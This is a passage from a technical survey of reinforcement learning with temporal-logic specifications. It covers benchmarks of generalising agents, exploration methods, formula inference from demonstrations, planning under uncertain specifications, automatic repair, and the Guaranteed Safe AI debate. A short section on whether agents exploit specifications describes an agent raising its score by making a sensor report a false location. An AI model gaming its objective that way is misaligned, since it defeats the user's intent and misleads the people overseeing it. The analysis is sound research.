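GenZ-LTL, by Guo and colleagues (2025), gives the policy only the current subgoal, so the network never has to process a sequence longer than those it was trained on. But the policy can't plan ahead. If two stores were equally close to the robot but one was much nearer to home, an agent that saw only "reach a store" would have no reason to prefer the store nearer home.

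#### How well they generalise

*SpecRLBench*, from April 2026, compares these three agents with two others. GCRL-LTL searches the automaton for a sequence of subgoals and passes them to a policy trained to reach individual goals. RAD-embeddings learns in advance to encode whole automata as lists of numbers. The benchmark has 19 variants of three environments. In the letter world, an agent moves on a grid and must reach some letters while avoiding others. In the zone world, simulated robots do the same with coloured regions, and in the third environment a robot arm with seven joints does so in three dimensions. The positions of the letters and regions in the first two differ in every episode. The environments output which propositions are true but give a default reward of 0, so each method has to supply its own learning signal.

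A typical task in the zone world is "avoid green until you reach blue or magenta, and from there avoid green until you reach yellow". This table shows the success rates for formulas of the kind used in training, followed by those for unfamiliar ones:

| Agent | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.04 | 0.37 → 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.85 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.82 |
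| RAD-embeddings | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

Each number is an average over five training runs with 100 test episodes each. LTL2Action almost never succeeds on unfamiliar formulas, while GenZ-LTL's success rate drops by at most four percentage points. At least on these tasks, seeing less of the formula evidently helps more with new formulas than planning ahead does. GenZ-LTL appears to come from the same research group as the benchmark, so an independent test would be valuable.

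The success rates of LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL fall steadily as the number of consecutive subgoals rises from 2 to 10. Adding regions to avoid also lowers the success rates of these agents and of GenZ-LTL. In the letter world, where the shortest route can be computed, every agent takes more steps than necessary on the tasks with regions to avoid.

The agents also break safety rules in tasks that never end. In the letter world, they had to keep visiting several letters and never touch certain others. GCRL-LTL broke the safety rule in 56% of episodes, DeepLTL in 37% and GenZ-LTL in 3%. DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL avoid dangers with a threshold that is hard to set for all formulas at once, while GenZ-LTL treats safety as a separate constraint. Even 3% is a problem for a specification that contains "always", because if an agent breaks the rule at this rate in every episode-length stretch,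 it will eventually break it with probability 1, and its true probability of satisfying the specification is 0.

The benchmark also places several robots in the zone world, each using a policy trained with only one robot present. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80% of episodes when the robots had independent tasks, and in 69% when they had to be in the same region at the same time. A central program tracks the formula for the whole group, but the robots can't signal each other when to wait.

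None of these agents has a guarantee like the one for an estimated model. Their success on a new formula depends on how similar it is to the training formulas, and *SpecRLBench* lists handling propositions that never occurred in training as an open problem.

### When success is rare

Training such agents, or even an agent for a single formula, is difficult because success is rare at first. Suppose an untrained robot has a 1/100 chance of completing each of three subgoals by accident. It then completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, and a surrogate reward for success is 0 on every attempt before the first success.

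The automaton can provide hints before the agent first succeeds. Kantaros and Wang (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives*, measure the distance from each automaton state to acceptance by counting transitions. For the courier, the distance is two before collection and one after it. When the agent explores, it sometimes picks the action most likely to reduce this distance instead of a random one. It finds that action by learning a model of the original MDP, without ever storing the product. The rewards stay the same, so a bad hint wastes time but doesn't change which policy is best.

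Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, use the automaton to generate extra rewards. They first assume, optimistically, that the agent can move to any neighbouring automaton state in one step, and compute the value of each automaton state under that assumption. The agent gets a positive reward for moving to a more valuable state and a negative one for moving back. As the agent gains experience, the transitions it has observed replace the optimistic assumption.

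Three more recent methods go further. They share neither test tasks nor baselines, so their numbers can't be used to rank them.

#### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) separates progress from safety. For each automaton state, a program extracts a list of subgoals that would advance the task and a condition that must hold to avoid permanent failure. For a courier that hasn't collected its parcel, the subgoal is the store and the condition is ¬x.

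The agent then learns two functions. One estimates the discounted reward for finishing the task, and the other estimates the lowest future safety value, where negative values mean a violation. The agent chooses the action with the highest reward estimate among those with a safety estimate above 0. Because the subgoals are part of the state, the agent can also learn from failed attempts through hindsight experience replay.

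The experiments used three simulated robots and five tasks, with five million steps of training. One baseline was the Logical Options Framework, which trains a separate policy for each subgoal and combines them. The other was a reward machine with additional rewards for progress. These are the success rates for the ant, a four-legged robot with eight joints:

| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical Options Framework | Reward machine |
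|---|---|---|---|
| goal 1, then goal 2 | 98.8% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| both goals in any order | 98.8% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
| one goal, never entering a region | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| no entry to the region before goal 1, then goal 2 | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| both goals again and again, never entering the region | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

For the last task, one complete round without a violation in 1,000 steps counted as success. The advantage is largest on tasks with safety constraints. Without them, the Logical Options Framework is sometimes better. For example, it scored 98.8% against 83.8% on the first task with a simple point-shaped robot.

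Both new components were necessary. Without hindsight replay, the average success rate on the first four tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the lowest future safety value with the usual discounted sum of costs, success on the tasks with safety constraints fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. They also trained a policy to reach three points inside a cabinet without touching the walls or the table, and ran it successfully on a real robot arm.

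The method is less suited to worlds with a lot of randomness, because the safety estimate is an average. If the courier's safety value is 1 for a run without a fall and −1 for a run with one, the short route averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is above the limit of 0, so the rule would allow the route despite its 20% risk of a fall. The method also requires a deterministic Büchi automaton, which excludes formulas such as F G h.

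#### Actor-Predictor

Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (November 2026) do not use an automaton in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*. One network, the predictor, takes the full history so far as input and estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the specification. A second network, the actor, chooses the action based on the current state and the output of the predictor's second-to-last layer. Training both networks requires only a program that checks whether completed runs satisfy the specification.

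The idea is that predicting success accurately requires the same information that an automaton would store. Suppose the courier uses the best policy for one delivery. At home, the courier's chance of completing the task is 0.9 before the trip and 1 afterwards, so a sufficiently accurate predictor can distinguish the two situations. Brozovich and colleagues prove that the predictor's features can replace the automaton state if the predictor's error is at most ε and, in every world state, the success probabilities for any two automaton states differ by more than 4ε.

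This condition can fail in simple cases. Suppose a robot must visit two equally distant stores, in either order, and is back home after visiting one of them. Its chance of success is the same whichever store remains, but it has to go in a different direction for each. The prediction alone can't distinguish these cases. The features may still distinguish them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

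In the first experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep visiting two landmarks, go to a yellow landmark after every visit to an orange one, and avoid both a red landmark and a second robot. Actor-Predictor reached an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 for CyclER and 0.057 for LCER, which both knew the automaton. Actor-Predictor learned most slowly because it received no reward for intermediate progress.

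The second task was to complete one errand n times and then another exactly n times, with n as large as possible. No finite automaton can check this for every n, since it would have to count without limit. Brozovich and colleagues therefore gave CyclER an automaton that counts to 15, which already has 137 states. CyclER reached n = 2, and two standard learning algorithms reached about 1. Actor-Predictor reached n = 9 in four of five training runs and got stuck at 1 in the fifth.

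The learned features resemble automaton states. A linear classifier predicted the true automaton state from them with 99.6% accuracy on the first task and 94% on the counting task. The features are also partly reusable. With a frozen predictor trained on one specification, a new actor reached a reward of 0.098 on another, compared with 0.108 when both the predictor and the actor learned the new task from scratch.

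#### Bayes-adaptive learning

In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (September 2026), Hau and Abate keep the automaton and learn a model of the world. The agent maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible transition functions, and updates it after every step. In a small world, this only requires counting transitions. Each planning state combines the state of the world, the belief and the automaton state.

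Before each action, the agent simulates many possible futures. For each one, it draws a transition function from its belief, tries out actions, and tracks the automaton's state. If the automaton enters a state from which it can't accept, the simulation stops with a value of 0. Because the belief also changes within the simulations, the agent can choose an action for the information it provides. Small rewards for progress through the automaton guide the search.

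The only baseline was LCRL, an earlier method that learns from rewards without a model:

| Task | Result, Bayes-adaptive | Result, LCRL | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| grid: reach one goal | 99.3% | 98.1% | 200 and 200 |
| grid: two goals in order, avoiding a region | 99.4% | 96.8% | 75 and 125 |
| grid: three goals in order | 99.8% | 99.5% | 75 and 125 |
| grid: two goals again and again | 4.5 rounds | 3.9 rounds | 300 and 400 |
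| balancing a pole on a cart, with a place to visit and one to avoid | 100% | 100% | 160 and 220 |

The final results are close, and the main gain is that learning takes fewer episodes. Without tracking the automaton during the simulations, the same planner completed the three-goal task in only 7.8% of trials. Without the rewards for progress, the success rate after 75 episodes was 5.7%, and the agent needed 175 episodes to learn the task.

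The grid has only 100 states, so these experiments are weak evidence about large problems. The episode counts also leave out the computing time for the simulations, which LCRL doesn't need.

An agent can also use its learned model to reduce safety violations during training. A cautious version of the agent checks its chosen action against the model and takes the second-best one if the risk of an immediate violation is too high. After 40 episodes of the task with two goals and a forbidden region, it had broken the safety rule 18.7 times on average, compared with 21.5 for the ordinary version. The belief describes the world rather than the task, so an agent could in principle keep it when the specification changes, but Hau and Abate's experiments treat each task separately.

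## Specifications that are inferred, uncertain or wrong

All the agents described so far receive a finished formula. Many people could show a robot how to fetch a parcel, but few could write G ¬x ∧ F(g ∧ F h), and experts make mistakes in formulas too. A program can try to infer the formula from examples instead. The examples usually fit more than one formula, so the robot may have to act without knowing which one its user means. If the formula is wrong, even a plan that satisfies it perfectly can fail to do what the user wants.

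### Inferring a formula from demonstrations

The usual way to learn a task from demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that explains the observed behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz repeat two criticisms of it, both of which matter most for teaching ethical behaviour. People can find a reward function hard to understand and correct, and some moral and social goals depend on the order of events in ways that a reward function can't represent. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore infer an LTL formula, which a person can read and reuse in other environments with the same propositions.

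They first need a measure of how badly a run violates a formula. A true-or-false answer is too coarse, because a robot that leaves home once and a robot that is hardly ever at home both simply fail G h. Their *violation cost* is the smallest discounted number of time steps that one has to delete so that the rest of the run satisfies the formula:

Viol(run, φ) = min over N of Σ γᵗ, summed over the steps t in N,

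where N ranges over the sets of steps whose deletion leaves a run that satisfies φ. Take G h with γ = 0.9. A courier that makes one trip to the store and then stays at home is away only at step 1, so its cost is 0.9. A courier that goes back and forth forever is away at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, which costs 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.74.

Every run satisfies "G true" at zero cost, so a low cost alone doesn't make a formula a good explanation. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore take the cost of the demonstrations and subtract the expected cost of an agent that picks its actions at random. "G true" then scores 0, and a formula gets a better (more negative) score the further the demonstrations' cost falls below the random agent's. To compute the random agent's cost, they modify the product MDP so that at each step the automaton either reads the label or skips it at a cost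 of 1. The expected cost is then an ordinary discounted sum, which a program can calculate given the transition probabilities.

The score has two versions. The state-based one uses only the states the demonstrator visited. The action-based one builds a policy from the demonstrator's choices and computes that policy's expected violation cost, so it also gives credit for attempts that failed through bad luck.

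Longer formulas can fit the demonstrations more closely, so the search also counts the symbols in each formula. It keeps every formula that no other candidate beats on both fit and length, and the designer chooses among them. The search uses genetic programming, recombining and mutating a population of 100 formulas over 50 generations. Kasenberg and Scheutz ran it 20 times for each version of the score in each of two small worlds, and considered only formulas that begin with G.

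In the first world, SlimChance, the action "try" leads to the good state with probability 0.01 and otherwise to the bad state, while "notry" always leads to the bad state. The demonstrator wanted to satisfy "G good" and always chose "try", but reached the good state only once in three demonstrations of ten steps. With the state-based score, 18 of the 20 searches returned "G false", a formula that no run can satisfy. With the action-based score, all 20 searches found "G good".

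The second world, CleaningWorld, has 77 states and contains a robot vacuum cleaner with a limited battery. The demonstrator's formula was G((X vacuum) U roomClean), roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". Every search instead returned G roomClean and G F roomClean, which are shorter and lead to the same behaviour in this world. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that these are arguably better descriptions of what the robot did. But formulas that lead to the same behaviour in one world may not do so in another. If the robot also had a mop, G F roomClean would let it mop, and the original formula would not.

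The action-based search in CleaningWorld took about nine hours on average. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that simple reward functions could express both tasks, and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably find them faster. Their experiments show that formulas can be inferred, but not that inferring them works better than inferring reward functions.

### Learning from good and bad policies

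In a random world, a single run may say little about the policy behind it. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, therefore compare whole policies, some marked as good and others as bad. Their program looks for a short specification that holds for all the good policies and none of the bad ones:

1. List LTL formulas in order of length, leaving out equivalent ones.
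2. Compute the probability of each formula under every policy with the model checker PRISM.
3. If the lowest probability among the good policies exceeds the highest among the bad ones by more than 0.05, return the formula with a threshold halfway between the two.
4. If no single formula works, combine several with "and" and "or".

The main test used a slippery frozen lake with two campsites, a and b, and several holes. An 8-by-8 grid represents the lake, and the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. These are three of the results, with ten good and ten bad policies for each pair of tasks:

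| Task of the good policies | Task of the bad policies | Learned specification | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach a, avoid holes | reach a | G ¬hole, probability above 0.76 | 1.8 s |
| reach a, avoid holes | only one of the two | ¬hole U a, probability above 0.76 | 3.4 s |
| reach a and b, avoid holes | reach only one campsite, avoid holes | F a above 0.5 and F b above 0.99 | 24.1 s |

The specification in the top row correctly describes how the two groups differ, but it isn't the task. G ¬hole alone doesn't require an agent to go to the campsite. Inference from small samples omits more of the task. When the true task was F(a ∧ F b), the specification inferred from ten policies was only F b. Larger samples added F a, but never the order of the two visits.

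Applied to the courier, the same procedure can return a specification far from the intended one. Suppose the only good policy makes one delivery by the long route, and the only bad one makes it by the short route. Several two-symbol formulas separate them, including F g and G ¬x, which each have probability 0.9 on the long route and 0.8 on the short one. But X h, "at home after one step", has probability 0.5 on the long route and 0 on the short one. The program picks the formula with the largest gap among the shortest ones, so it would return "X h with probability above 0.25". The best policy for X h is to wait at home. If the user adds that policy as a second bad example, X h and G ¬x no longer separate the good policy from the bad ones, and the program returns F g with a threshold of 0.85.

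### Planning with a belief over formulas

When the examples leave several formulas open, the robot can keep them all and plan with a probability for each. Shah and colleagues define the specification as such a belief over a finite set of formulas, each with a safety part and a co-safe part. A run scores 1 for a formula it satisfies and −1 for one it violates. There are several reasonable ways to combine these scores:

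| Criterion | Score of a run | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | the score for the likeliest formula only | one formula dominates or computing time is short |
| Maximum coverage | the sum over all formulas, with equal weight | each formula comes from a different expert |
| Minimum regret | the sum over all formulas, weighted by probability | the formulas come from demonstrations |
| Chance constrained | the weighted sum over the likeliest formulas that together have probability at least 1 − δ | there are many unlikely formulas |

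In their example, a robot must eventually reach place b and never enter place t. The likelier formula, with probability 0.7, requires nothing else. The other, with probability 0.3, also requires a visit to place a before b. Under minimum regret, the possible outcomes have these scores:

- If the robot visits a and then b, it satisfies both formulas and scores 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.
- If it goes straight to b, it satisfies only the likelier formula and scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
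- If it enters t, it violates both and scores −0.7 − 0.3 = −1.

The robot therefore visits a first, although that is probably unnecessary. Under the "most likely" criterion, it would have no reason to.

Now suppose the detour carries a risk q of ending in t. Its expected score is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q, which is above 0.4 when q is below 0.3. The robot takes the detour exactly when the risk is smaller than the probability that leaving out a would be a mistake.

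The task definition thus includes numbers again, as weights on formulas. Unlike the rewards in R, these weights are probabilities, so new evidence can correct them. But they measure only how likely a formula is to be the right one, not how bad it would be to violate it. If the robot had to go to place a to switch off a hot stove, a weight of 0.3 would be a poor guide to how much the detour matters.

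The choice of criterion can also reverse the plan. In another example, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 forbid a place that a third, with probability 0.8, requires the robot to visit. The maximum-coverage plan satisfies the two unlikely formulas because this criterion counts formulas without weighting them by probability, while the minimum-regret plan satisfies the third.

#### One automaton for all the formulas

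To plan with a belief, Shah and colleagues apply formula progression to all the formulas at once and use the list of rewritten formulas as the automaton state. The agent receives the score as a reward once every formula is satisfied, violated or reduced to its safety part. The task has to end then, because a later violation of the safety part would not count.

The number of lists can grow exponentially with the number of formulas, but many combinations are impossible. In the example with places a and b, the separate automata have four and three states, but only five of the twelve pairs can occur because no run can satisfy the stricter formula and violate the looser one.

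The main experiment used a robot arm that sets a dinner table with eight objects. The dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl form a stack, so the robot must place them in that order. An earlier program had inferred a belief over 25 formulas from 30 human demonstrations, and the true formula was only the fourth likeliest. The automaton for all 25 has 3,025 states. With 256 possible states of the table, the product has 774,400. Each criterion led to a policy that the robot carried out 20 times, followed by 20,000 runs in simulation:

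| Criterion | Formulas used | Automaton states | Robot runs with a violation | Violations in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering rules, and the robot broke that rule about half the time, as expected if it put two objects down in random order. Using three formulas removed nearly all the violations, even though none of them was the true formula, evidently because at least one of them contained the missing rule.

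However, caution reduces the variety of orders a policy uses. In simulation, the minimum-regret policy used only 1,962 of the 6,720 different orders that the true formula allows. The chance-constrained policies used more than 4,000 each.

#### Asking the teacher

A robot that tries to satisfy every plausible formula may follow rules that nobody intended, and more demonstrations can make this worse. In the inference method that produced the dinner-table belief, each demonstration that fits two formulas doubles the odds in favour of the one with an extra clause. Suppose a courier's teacher happens to leave at once in every demonstration, and a second formula matches the correct one but also requires leaving at once. If the two formulas start out equally likely, five demonstrations make the stricter one 32 times as likely as the correct one.

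*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) instead has the robot perform the run whose acceptability is most uncertain, which a teacher then accepts or rejects. With the 0.3/0.7 belief, the robot would go straight to b, since the teacher accepts this run with probability 0.7. The outcomes of the other runs are certain, so they would teach the robot nothing. An acceptance nearly rules out the stricter formula, and a rejection nearly rules out the looser one.

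They tested this on randomly generated tasks, with 200 simulations for each number of questions from one to six. The robot's final belief was closer to the true formula than after the same number of runs with demonstrations only. Demonstrations alone left the robot about as confident, but more often in the wrong formula. In a study, 27 participants each gave two demonstrations and answered three questions, after which the robot made no mistakes in any test run. The study assumed that teachers judge every run correctly, which is easier for a task with five pieces of tableware than for one with a subtle social rule.

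### When a correct plan does the wrong thing

Even when the formula is settled and the planner has made no errors, a plan can fail because the labels are wrong. If someone mistakenly labels the courier's home {g, h} instead of {h}, the robot counts as satisfying F(g ∧ F h) at step 0, so the planner computes that waiting at home is the best policy. The true satisfaction probability of that policy is 0, but the mistake raises the computed probability from 0.9 to 1, so a designer who looks only at that number would think the plan had improved.

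Labels can also be too coarse. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, describe a simulated nine-room building where a target region included a room that the agent could enter but not leave. Agents trained on this specification succeeded only 15% of the time.

A robot can satisfy a formula trivially, without doing what the user wanted. A user who wants deliveries might write G ¬x ∧ G(g → F h), which means "never fall, and whenever you have been at the store, get home afterwards". A robot that never goes to the store satisfies this with probability 1, while one that makes a delivery does so with probability only 0.9, so the planner again keeps the robot at home. One can detect this by replacing part of the formula with "false" and recomputing the probability. Replacing F h this way gives G ¬x ∧ G ¬g. The robot that stays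 at home still satisfies the formula with probability 1, so the requirement to return home played no part in its success. For the robot that makes deliveries, the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.

A third source of error is a relevant fact that no label records. If two runs have the same trace, no formula can accept one and reject the other. In the courier example, the task is to bring home a parcel, but h, g and x describe only where the robot is. If the store is out of parcels one time in ten, making one trip by the long route brings home a parcel with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but still satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. A more accurate P wouldn't reveal the difference. The designer has to add a proposition for "carrying the parcel" and separate states for when it is true and when it is false.

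#### Do agents exploit specifications less than rewards?

Agents may exploit formulas less than rewards, partly because an agent that has completely satisfied a formula has nothing more to gain. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) exclude unbounded scores from their safety specifications for this reason in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The courier kept going out until it fell when it was rewarded for every store visit, but it stops after one delivery when it follows the formula.

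The advantage comes from the upper limit, though, not from the use of logic. Bounded reward functions, which Dalrymple and colleagues count among the possible specifications, share it. The pressure also remains wherever success is uncertain. An agent with a satisfaction probability of 0.9 gains from anything that raises that probability to 0.91, including a way to make a sensor report g in the wrong place. Dalrymple and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to specifications, since a simple stand-in for "harm" may match people's judgements in ordinary situations but fail once a capable planner optimises for it.

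They argue for bounded specifications without testing the claim directly. A direct test would give the same agents a reward function and a formula for the same task, written with equal care, and count the unintended solutions under each. The dinner-table experiment covers only the formula side. In 8 of 20 runs, the robot broke a rule missing from its formula, which is the same kind of failure that an incomplete reward function produces.

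### Repairing a specification automatically

AutoSpec, the program that Ambadkar and colleagues presented in December 2025, changes a specification when an agent fails to learn it. It works with specifications that combine reach-avoid tasks through "then" and "or", and represents them as a graph with one reach-avoid task per edge. For each edge on which the agent does badly, it examines sample runs and tries several repairs in turn:

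| Problem | Repair | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|
| the target region contains a trap | keep only the part that runs have reached | 15% → 85% |
| the shortest path uses a dangerous passage | forbid the area where runs failed | 30% → 75% |
| the target is too far away | add a waypoint midway along successful runs | 20% → 90% |
| some starting states are hopeless | keep the starting states of successful runs | 40% → 80% |

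If none of these is enough, AutoSpec looks for a detour through another region named in the specification. In a building with 100 rooms and randomly placed walls, the repairs raised the success rate from about 20% to about 60% and increased the average computing time from 240 to 390 seconds.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying the new specification also satisfies the old one, so no policy is more likely to satisfy the new specification than the old. A perfect planner would gain nothing from the repairs, which help only because the narrower task is easier to learn. The repairs also depend on some early success. When the learning algorithm spread its exploration over all edges at once, parts of the 100-room task had no successful runs on which AutoSpec could base repairs.

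The same proof implies that AutoSpec can't allow a run that the original specification wrongly forbids, so it can't fix the overly strict formulas that demonstrations can produce. It also can't detect a rule that the user forgot. If the specification omits the order of the plates, a table set in the wrong order counts as a success and doesn't trigger a repair.

### What a proof of satisfaction covers

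Dalrymple and colleagues propose *guaranteed safe AI*, an approach in which AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. It needs a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system satisfies the specification in the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Planning in a reward-free MDP is a small version of this, in which P and the labels are the world model, the formula is the specification, and a model checker is the verifier.

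For the courier, a verifier can prove that the policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 if the transition probabilities and labels are exactly as stated, but the proof doesn't show that they are. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple estimate of how much model error weakens such a guarantee. If a policy provably satisfies a specification over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, then the policy satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.99 for ten steps, 0.37 for a thousand and less than 0.0001 for ten thousand. For a specification such as G ¬x, which applies at every step forever, the bound is 0.

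The estimate also takes the specification for granted. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything that people might want in every context). Hand-written formulas for limited properties, like the courier's, are at level 3. Engineers routinely write such formulas for aircraft and robots, but a formula that stops a chatbot from giving harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a very detailed model of the world. One suggestion from Dalrymple and colleagues is to use a probability distribution over specifications, as in the dinner-table experiment.

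Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather list the possible threats and examine each one directly.

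*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be reliable without being exact, as long as it allows for everything that might happen. For example, it can specify that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value. Interval MDPs do this for probabilities: the courier's guarantee of 0.78 on the short route holds for any true probabilities within the bounds. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup controller if they diverge. The verifier then only needs to show that the backup could still take over safely during the next few steps.

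This reply works well for errors in the probabilities. It is less convincing for missing facts, because widening the intervals doesn't add a parcel that the model leaves out, and a monitor can compare only what the model predicts. A commenter on Dickson's essay gives a software example in which it is realistic to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but much harder to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database server on the internet through a series of harmless-looking requests. The second proof would first have to describe every way the rest of the world could be damaged. Better automated provers reduce the work of verification, but they don't supply that description.

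Steve Omohundro, who supports provable safety, replies in the same discussion that engineers needn't verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. He describes building infrastructure that a specified class of attackers provably can't break in specified ways, such as hardware that doesn't leak its cryptographic keys. This is a narrower aim than proving that an AI system always behaves safely. The designers choose both the system and the vocabulary, so they are much more likely to write down every fact the specification needs.

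## Impossible tasks, ties and costs

Even a formula that states exactly what the user wants can leave a planner with nothing to choose between. Suppose the courier has to patrol, visiting the store and home again and again forever:

G F g ∧ G F h.

A robot that keeps making trips forever eventually falls with probability 1, and one that stops violates the formula. Every policy therefore has satisfaction probability 0, so a planner that compares only this number ranks a policy that makes no trips as high as any other.

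Most users would still prefer some of these policies to others. A trip by the long route ends at the store with probability 0.9, so a robot that always takes it makes 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9 collections on average before it falls. The average on the short route is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4.

Ties also occur at the top of the scale. If both routes were safe, every robot that never stopped patrolling would score 1, even if it made only one trip every million steps. Effort doesn't affect the score even when scores differ, as they do for a single delivery.

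### Tasks that no policy can satisfy

*Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints* (Guo and Zavlanos, 2017) gives a simpler case than the courier's patrol. A robot alternates between a base station and a cell that contains an obstacle 1% of the time. Its task is to keep visiting the base and never meet an obstacle, but it eventually meets one with probability 1. Most earlier planning methods return no solution for such a task.

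The simplest solution is to require a fixed number of rounds. The courier's best chance of completing n rounds without a fall is 0.9ⁿ, compared with 0.8ⁿ if it always takes the short route. For three rounds, the chances are 0.729 and 0.512. This version needs no reward, but someone has to choose n, and the plan comes with no guarantee after the last round.

Guo and Zavlanos keep the task infinite and plan one round at a time. Their method looks for states that the robot could in principle keep visiting forever, even if its actions sometimes lead elsewhere. It then minimises the expected cost of a round, with a penalty d for ending up in a bad state. Suppose each of the courier's steps costs 1, except that a fall costs d. From one visit to the store to the next, the expected costs are:

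- short route: 1 + 0.8 + 0.2d = 1.8 + 0.2d
- long route: 1 + 1.9 + 0.1d = 2.9 + 0.1d

The long route has the lower cost if d is above 11. The model now contains a cost function and a penalty that the formula doesn't determine. The guarantee covers a single round, which the robot completes with probability 0.9, and its chance of completing seven rounds is below one half.

The method also lets a robot continue after violating the formula, by choosing the action expected to violate it least from then on. This would help a robot that can leave a forbidden area, but not a courier robot that has fallen down a stairwell and can't get out.

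Another way to handle an impossible task is to satisfy as much of its formula as possible. *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (2020) describes a robot that must keep collecting data and uploading it at three stations. When obstacles are certain to surround one station, the planner drops that station and chooses the paths with the least violation and cost. When the obstacles are unlikely, it still attempts the whole task.

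This works well if the parts of a task are valuable separately, but the parts of the courier's patrol are not. A robot that waits at home is certain to satisfy one of the two parts, G F h, while a robot that patrols until it falls satisfies neither, so counting satisfied parts would keep the courier at home. The violation cost that Kasenberg and Scheutz use to infer formulas is a finer measure, but any such measure requires a decision about which violations are small.

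### Discounted logics

A discounted temporal logic gives less weight to what happens later. One example is geometric LTL, which uses random time limits. Suppose only the G in G F g has such a limit, and it runs out with probability 0.1 per step. The robot then succeeds if, at every step until the limit runs out, it is at the store or will get there later.

If the robot's last visit to the store is at step k, the limit runs out in time with probability 1 − 0.9ᵏ⁺¹. Averaging this probability over all runs breaks the tie between the policies, giving 0.70 for always taking the long route, 0.43 for always taking the short one and 0 for never leaving home.

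However, the robot can do better than 0.70 by waiting at home for 100 steps and then making one trip by the long route. The time limit has almost certainly run out by then, so the robot succeeds with probability close to 0.9. Waiting 200 steps is slightly better still, and however long the robot waits, a longer wait would be better. To prevent such delays, the designer has to give F a time limit too, so that each visit must come reasonably soon.

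The designer could also give a discounted reward of 1 for each visit to the store. The robot then has no reason to delay, but the long route is better only if γ is above 0.875, the same threshold as for a single delivery. In both cases, the discount parameters affect which policy is best, and a high score no longer means that the robot is likely to patrol forever. Geometric LTL does, however, have the PAC guarantee that ordinary LTL lacks.

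### Degrees of satisfaction

*Signal temporal logic* describes measurements that change over time, such as distances and speeds, and its operators usually have explicit time intervals. Besides true or false, it can give each run a *robustness score*. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use these rules:

- The score of "f is greater than b" is f − b.
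- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- G takes the lowest score in its time interval, and F takes the highest.

A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it doesn't.

Suppose the courier must always stay more than 0.5 metres from the stairs and get within 1 metre of the store during the next minute. If it comes no closer than 0.8 metres to the stairs and gets within 0.4 metres of the store, its score is min(0.8 − 0.5, 1 − 0.4) = 0.3. If it reaches the store but passes the stairs at 0.6 metres, its score is 0.1. A courier that gets no closer than 20 metres to the store scores −19. The score separates runs that would otherwise tie, but the model has to include the distances. If one condition concerned metres and another battery charge, someone would also have to decide how many metres equal one per cent of charge.

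The robustness score doesn't solve the patrol problem. Suppose that for the next hour, the robot must always be less than a minute away from its next visit to the store. After a fall, it stays at a fixed distance from the store, and G takes the lowest score. A robot that falls after nine rounds therefore gets the same score as one that falls after four, provided both fall well before the hour is over. Averaging the scores also loses the link to the probability of success, as in the earlier example of the courier that always stopped halfway to the store.

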